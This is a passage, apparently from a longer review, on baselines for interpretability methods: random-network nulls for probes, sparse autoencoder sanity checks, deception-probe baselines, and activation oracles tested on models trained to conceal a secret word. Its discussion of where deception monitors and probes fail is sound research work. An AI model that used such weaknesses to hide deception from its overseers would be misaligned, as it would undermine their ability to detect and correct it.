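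With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer can pass at the 0.05 level only if its probe beats the probes on all 20. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would lower the cut-off to about 0.004, which would take at least 239 copies to reach. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that pretraining added nothing, and the pretrained model's advantage clearly grew in the later layers. The experiment does show, however, that a comparison with random guessing establishes little.

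The researchers also trained probes to predict each word's part of speech. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as in earlier work, but probes on random networks again set a much higher baseline than guessing the most common category. This makes sense because the word alone often reveals its part of speech; "the", for example, is almost always an article. The researchers suggest adding a task whose answer a linear probe can't get from the tokens alone.

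The third experiment examined the claim that language models learn a map of the world. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activations on their names. They compared the model with 100 copies that had random layers but kept the trained embeddings. Probes on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45. Probes on activations after the random layers still reached about 0.38, so most of the geographical information a probe finds in the last layer could have come from the embeddings.

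The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the null results. The improvement is therefore reliable, but it could still be small. If the standard deviation of R² across random copies were only 0.002, an improvement of 0.05 would be 25 standard deviations. The trained layers apparently add some geographical information, but the embeddings are also trained, so comparing the layers with this null doesn't show how much the model learned in total.

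Random copies need no new training of the language model, so the test is feasible for large models. The paper also lists nulls that take less compute, including reinitialising one block of layers, using a partially trained checkpoint, and applying a random rotation to the activations. A rotation is useless for testing an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way gives exactly the same scores. It is more useful for testing a claim about single neurons, since it mixes them together.

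### Information that a network doesn't use

A probe that beats every random copy still shows only that the information is present. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed in 2021 that probes can recover features a network encodes but doesn't use for its task, for instance because the embeddings already contained them. A deception probe could detect that a prompt mentions lying, even if this has no effect on the model's answer.

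Researchers can test whether a network uses certain information by removing it from the activations. But the output may hardly change if the network has a second source of that information, as with deleting part of a scan. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network. The input *X* is 0 or 1, two internal nodes *A* and *B* both copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either node is 1.

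Switching off *A* changes nothing, because *B* still passes on the input. Explanations that include only *A*, only *B*, or both all predict every output correctly, and choosing the simplest leaves a tie between *A* and *B*. If we instead force *A* to 1 while *X* is 0, the output becomes 1, which the explanation with only *B* fails to predict. Forcing *B* to 1 likewise rules out the explanation with only *A*.

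The paper calls this problem non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. It describes this as a more fundamental problem than missing baselines, and passing a test against random networks as a low bar. Probes have a related problem, since probes with different weights can fit the same text labels equally well but highlight different tokens, as the two-component example in the section on monitors showed.

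The remedy is harder to apply to a large network than to the tiny one, whose designers knew which intervention would separate the explanations. Finding the right interventions in a large network is an open problem. Non-identifiability also matters less for a monitor that only has to flag whole texts than for a claim that the highlighted tokens caused the model's behaviour. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

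### Sparse autoencoders on data with known features

SAEs, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions, also score every token. An SAE's encoder computes how strongly each token activates each of its many units, called latents, and its decoder has one direction for each latent. Researchers interpret a latent by looking at the tokens that activate it.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs recover known directions from artificial activations. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They trained four SAE designs on these activations, each with 3,200 latents, and counted a true direction as recovered if at least one decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with it.

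In the more realistic version, some directions occurred thousands of times as often as others. All four designs reached an explained variance of 0.71, so their squared reconstruction error was 29 percent of the data's variance. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, while TopK recovered 43 percent.

The gap is less mysterious once we take frequency into account. Korznikov and colleagues drew the frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10<sup>-5.5</sup> to 10<sup>-1.2</sup>. The most common share *f* of the directions then accounts for about

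1 - 10<sup>-4.3*f*</sup>

of all occurrences. For the most common 8 percent, this is about 55 percent. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively common directions, so they could rebuild much of the data while missing most of the list. This would still be a serious weakness in safety work, where the concept of interest may be rare.

Frequency can't explain the results in the simpler version, where all directions were equally common. BatchTopK explained about 67 percent of the variance there but recovered only three of the 3,200 directions, while TopK recovered 99.9 percent. TopK's success shows that the directions could be found, so a method can reconstruct the data well without finding the right directions. The artificial directions occurred independently, unlike concepts in real text, but TopK also recovered directions best on a separate benchmark with correlated features.

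### Freezing part of the autoencoder

For real language models, nobody has a list of the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines that can learn less:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random weights and learns only its activation thresholds and the decoder.
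- The soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The table gives results for BatchTopK on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, with about 160 of 73,728 latents active at a time. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best latent for a concept, such as the topic of a news story. Random guessing would score 0.50. The editing test swaps latent values between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak in Paris.

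| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. However, the probing score comes from the frozen-decoder baseline and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline matched the fully trained SAEs on every measure. Across their models, layers and designs, with three seeds each, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

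An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, because the editing score averages success in changing the intended attribute and success in leaving others alone. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen decoder that explained none of the variance scored 0.485 and the fully trained SAE of the same design scored 0.527, so the test barely separates a working SAE from a useless one on that model. It separates them better on Gemma's middle layer, where the frozen decoder scored 0.554, much closer to the score for doing nothing than to the full SAE's 0.720.

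#### How random is a soft-frozen direction?

The soft-frozen decoder has the best editing score, but its cosine similarity limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given concept, with a typical cosine similarity of 1/√2,304, or about 0.02. Turning 37 degrees towards the concept can raise the similarity to about 0.6, nearly 30 times the typical chance value, and a direction that has turned this far contains a lot of learned information.

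Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of lining up closely with an arbitrary concept. Their calculation is correct, but a similarity of 0.6 may be enough to score well, especially when many latents are used together.

They also tried tighter limits. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, a direction can turn by only 18 degrees and reach a similarity of about 0.31 with a concept. The editing score was still 0.681, and the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637. The objection therefore does not successfully defend the benchmarks, because directions that have moved very little still score well on them. But the editing score dropped to about 0.55 when the directions could not move at all, so the learned part of the directions matters for editing even when it is small.

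The frozen decoder is not a fully random baseline for probing either, because probing uses the latents' activity, which comes from this baseline's trained encoder. The frozen encoder is the more relevant comparison. It scores 0.638, which is 0.138 above chance, while the full SAE scores 0.221 above chance, so random encoder weights achieve about 62 percent of the full SAE's improvement over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a large dictionary will always contain some latents that happen to correlate with a concept. The activations also come from a trained language model, so even a random projection of them can contain learned information.

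They present their results as a criticism of the benchmarks, not of SAEs in general. For a new design, they recommend training all three baselines on the same data and reporting the gap on each measure separately.

Comparisons between seeds also need a random baseline. In a dictionary of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match for any given direction has an expected cosine similarity of about 0.15 by chance alone. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* measures agreement between seeds against this kind of baseline. In its experiments with limited training compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity of directions between seeds was within 1.5 percent of the random value.

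### Autoencoders trained on random language models

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE and kept the trained language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they randomised the whole model, and in another they kept the trained embeddings.

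To score a latent, one language model writes an explanation of what activates it. A language model then reads texts with some tokens marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the latent was active on the marked tokens. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest Pythia model and were further apart for the smaller models.

Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding. The scores fell almost to chance, which shows that the scoring method doesn't give high scores indiscriminately and that a consistent vector for each token is important for the high scores.

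Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve structure already in the text. Suppose a token's vector is a sum of a few directions from a long list, *x* = *Dz*, where most entries of *z* are zero. Multiplying *x* by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The directions change, but the same few entries of *z* are nonzero, so a sparse autoencoder can still find them. In small simulations, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect is more important in language models.

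Trained and random models differ on a simpler measure, though the explanation scores don't show the difference. For each latent, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of its activity over different tokens. A latent that responds only to "file" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise this way.

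SAE researchers made a similar point in a forum thread on the paper's first version, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE...* One commenter noted that single-token latents are the easiest to explain, and that all three random-model examples they saw in the paper's appendix were single-token latents. Another commenter blamed the evaluation methods and predicted that features from random models would be qualitatively much worse. The thread also quotes an experiment Anthropic published in 2023, in which an SAE on a random one-layer model found many single-token features but few others that the researchers could interpret.

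The entropy results support these replies, and Heap and colleagues say they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing beyond what random models contain. But the average explanation score still isn't evidence of learning. A fairer comparison would match latents by entropy and test whether the trained model's latents are easier to explain than equally broad latents from a random model. In a monitor built on an SAE, a latent that responds to one token is in effect a keyword search, even if a language model can explain it well.

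### Baselines for deception probes

Random networks are a weak baseline for a deception probe if the training texts contain obvious clues. A classifier that reads only the text is a stronger baseline because it can use everything in the wording. *Caught in the Act* (2025) compares linear probes on six models with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which read the arguments and rated how deceptive they were.

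If the text classifier does as well as the probe, using the activations may have no benefit except needing less compute. If the probe does better, that may be because it was trained on labelled examples of the task and a prompted language model was not. Comparing the probe with a text classifier trained on the same labels would remove that advantage.

*Caught in the Act* also describes two checks for correlated features. The first is to train a classifier, remove its direction from the activations and train another, repeating this to count how many directions predict deception. This can show that the information is spread across several directions, but all of them could still reflect writing style or topic. The second uses gradients to see what contributes to the classification, and has the same weaknesses as other gradient maps.

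*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes simple baselines and an estimate of the best possible result. The simplest probe has nothing to tune, because its direction is the average activation for deceptive answers minus the average for truthful ones. If a more complicated probe does no better, its extra parameters aren't helping.

To estimate the best possible result, the researchers split each test dataset in half, train a new probe on one half and test it on the other. They use activations from a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. If a probe trained on another dataset scores 0.60 and the new probe scores 0.95, a linear probe can separate the two classes, but the old probe doesn't use the information that separates them. If both score 0.60, the activations may lack that information, or a linear probe may be unable to extract it. A score of 0.95 doesn't prove that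 the new probe detects deception, because both halves share any quirks of the dataset.

Choosing among many probes also requires a baseline. Natarajan and colleagues found that selecting one probe for all kinds of deception raised AUROC by 0.032, while matching probes to types of deception after seeing the results raised it by 0.108. Some of the larger gain could come from picking probes that scored well by chance. With 100 honest and 100 deceptive answers, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the best of 2,000 independent useless probes would score about 0.64 on average. The effect would be smaller for real probes because they resemble one another, and repeating the whole selection with shuffled labels would measure it. In Natarajan and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, targeted probes often beat the baseline even when the type of deception was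 known in advance, so the gain is probably not all luck.

### Tools that describe activations in words

Some newer tools translate activations into sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and insert the rescaled activations at those positions. A user can then ask, for example, what the other model's instructions were.

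A correct answer may come from the input text rather than from anything the model did with it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested this by comparing two tools, LIT and Patchscopes, with a baseline that had no access to the activations. The baseline was the same language model, given only the original text and the question. The questions were about facts such as the currency of a country named in the input. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

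| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did worst even though it had more chances to get the answer right. It produced a separate output for each layer, and an answer counted as correct if it appeared in any of them.

The tools never receive the input text directly, so they do read something from the activations. To test whether they could be recovering the text itself, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary language model. This method also averaged 0.64 on Llama3 across the six kinds of question. LIT kept an advantage on questions about athletes, so the text may not explain every answer. But these questions can't be used to show that a tool reveals what a model knows beyond its input.

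A further experiment gave the describing model knowledge that the target model lacked. The describing model then tended to fabricate answers from its own knowledge. For example, if the activations contain only the name "Alice" and the describing model has learned which country she comes from, it may name that country even though the target model lacks that information.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) also lists reconstructed text as an obstacle to evaluating these tools, along with vague and invented answers. Its four changes to training made the oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

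A better test uses information that appears nowhere in the text. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) examined when to trust an oracle's answer, using models that had learned a secret word in training but did not reveal it in their outputs. Scoring each possible word gave the highest accuracy and the most informative confidence, but this requires a list of the possible words. Without a list, asking the oracle 20 times and measuring how often its answers agreed gave the best-calibrated confidence.

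Agreement can still be misleading if the oracle is biased toward certain words. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checks for this by counting how often each secret word appears in descriptions of models with a different secret. Most words rarely appeared, but for one language model "book" appeared in 40 percent of the descriptions where it was not the secret word. A description counted if any of four samples contained the word, so the rate per sample would be about 12 percent if the samples were independent.

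Suppose one model in ten had "book" as its secret, and the same tool mentioned "book" for 90 percent of those models. Among 100 models, it would mention the word correctly for 9 and wrongly for 36 of the other 90, so a fifth of the mentions would be right. Models with different secrets are a more useful null here than models with random weights. An oracle isn't trained on activations from a random network and might produce nonsense for them, which would make any sensible answer look impressive by comparison.

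An oracle can also fail to mention a concept that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence from the oracle's ability to put it into words, and finds that fine-tuned oracles have blind spots for specific concepts. A researcher can check for a blind spot by training a simple probe for the concept on the same activations. If the probe detects the concept and beats its own baselines, the oracle's failure to mention it is not evidence that the concept is absent.
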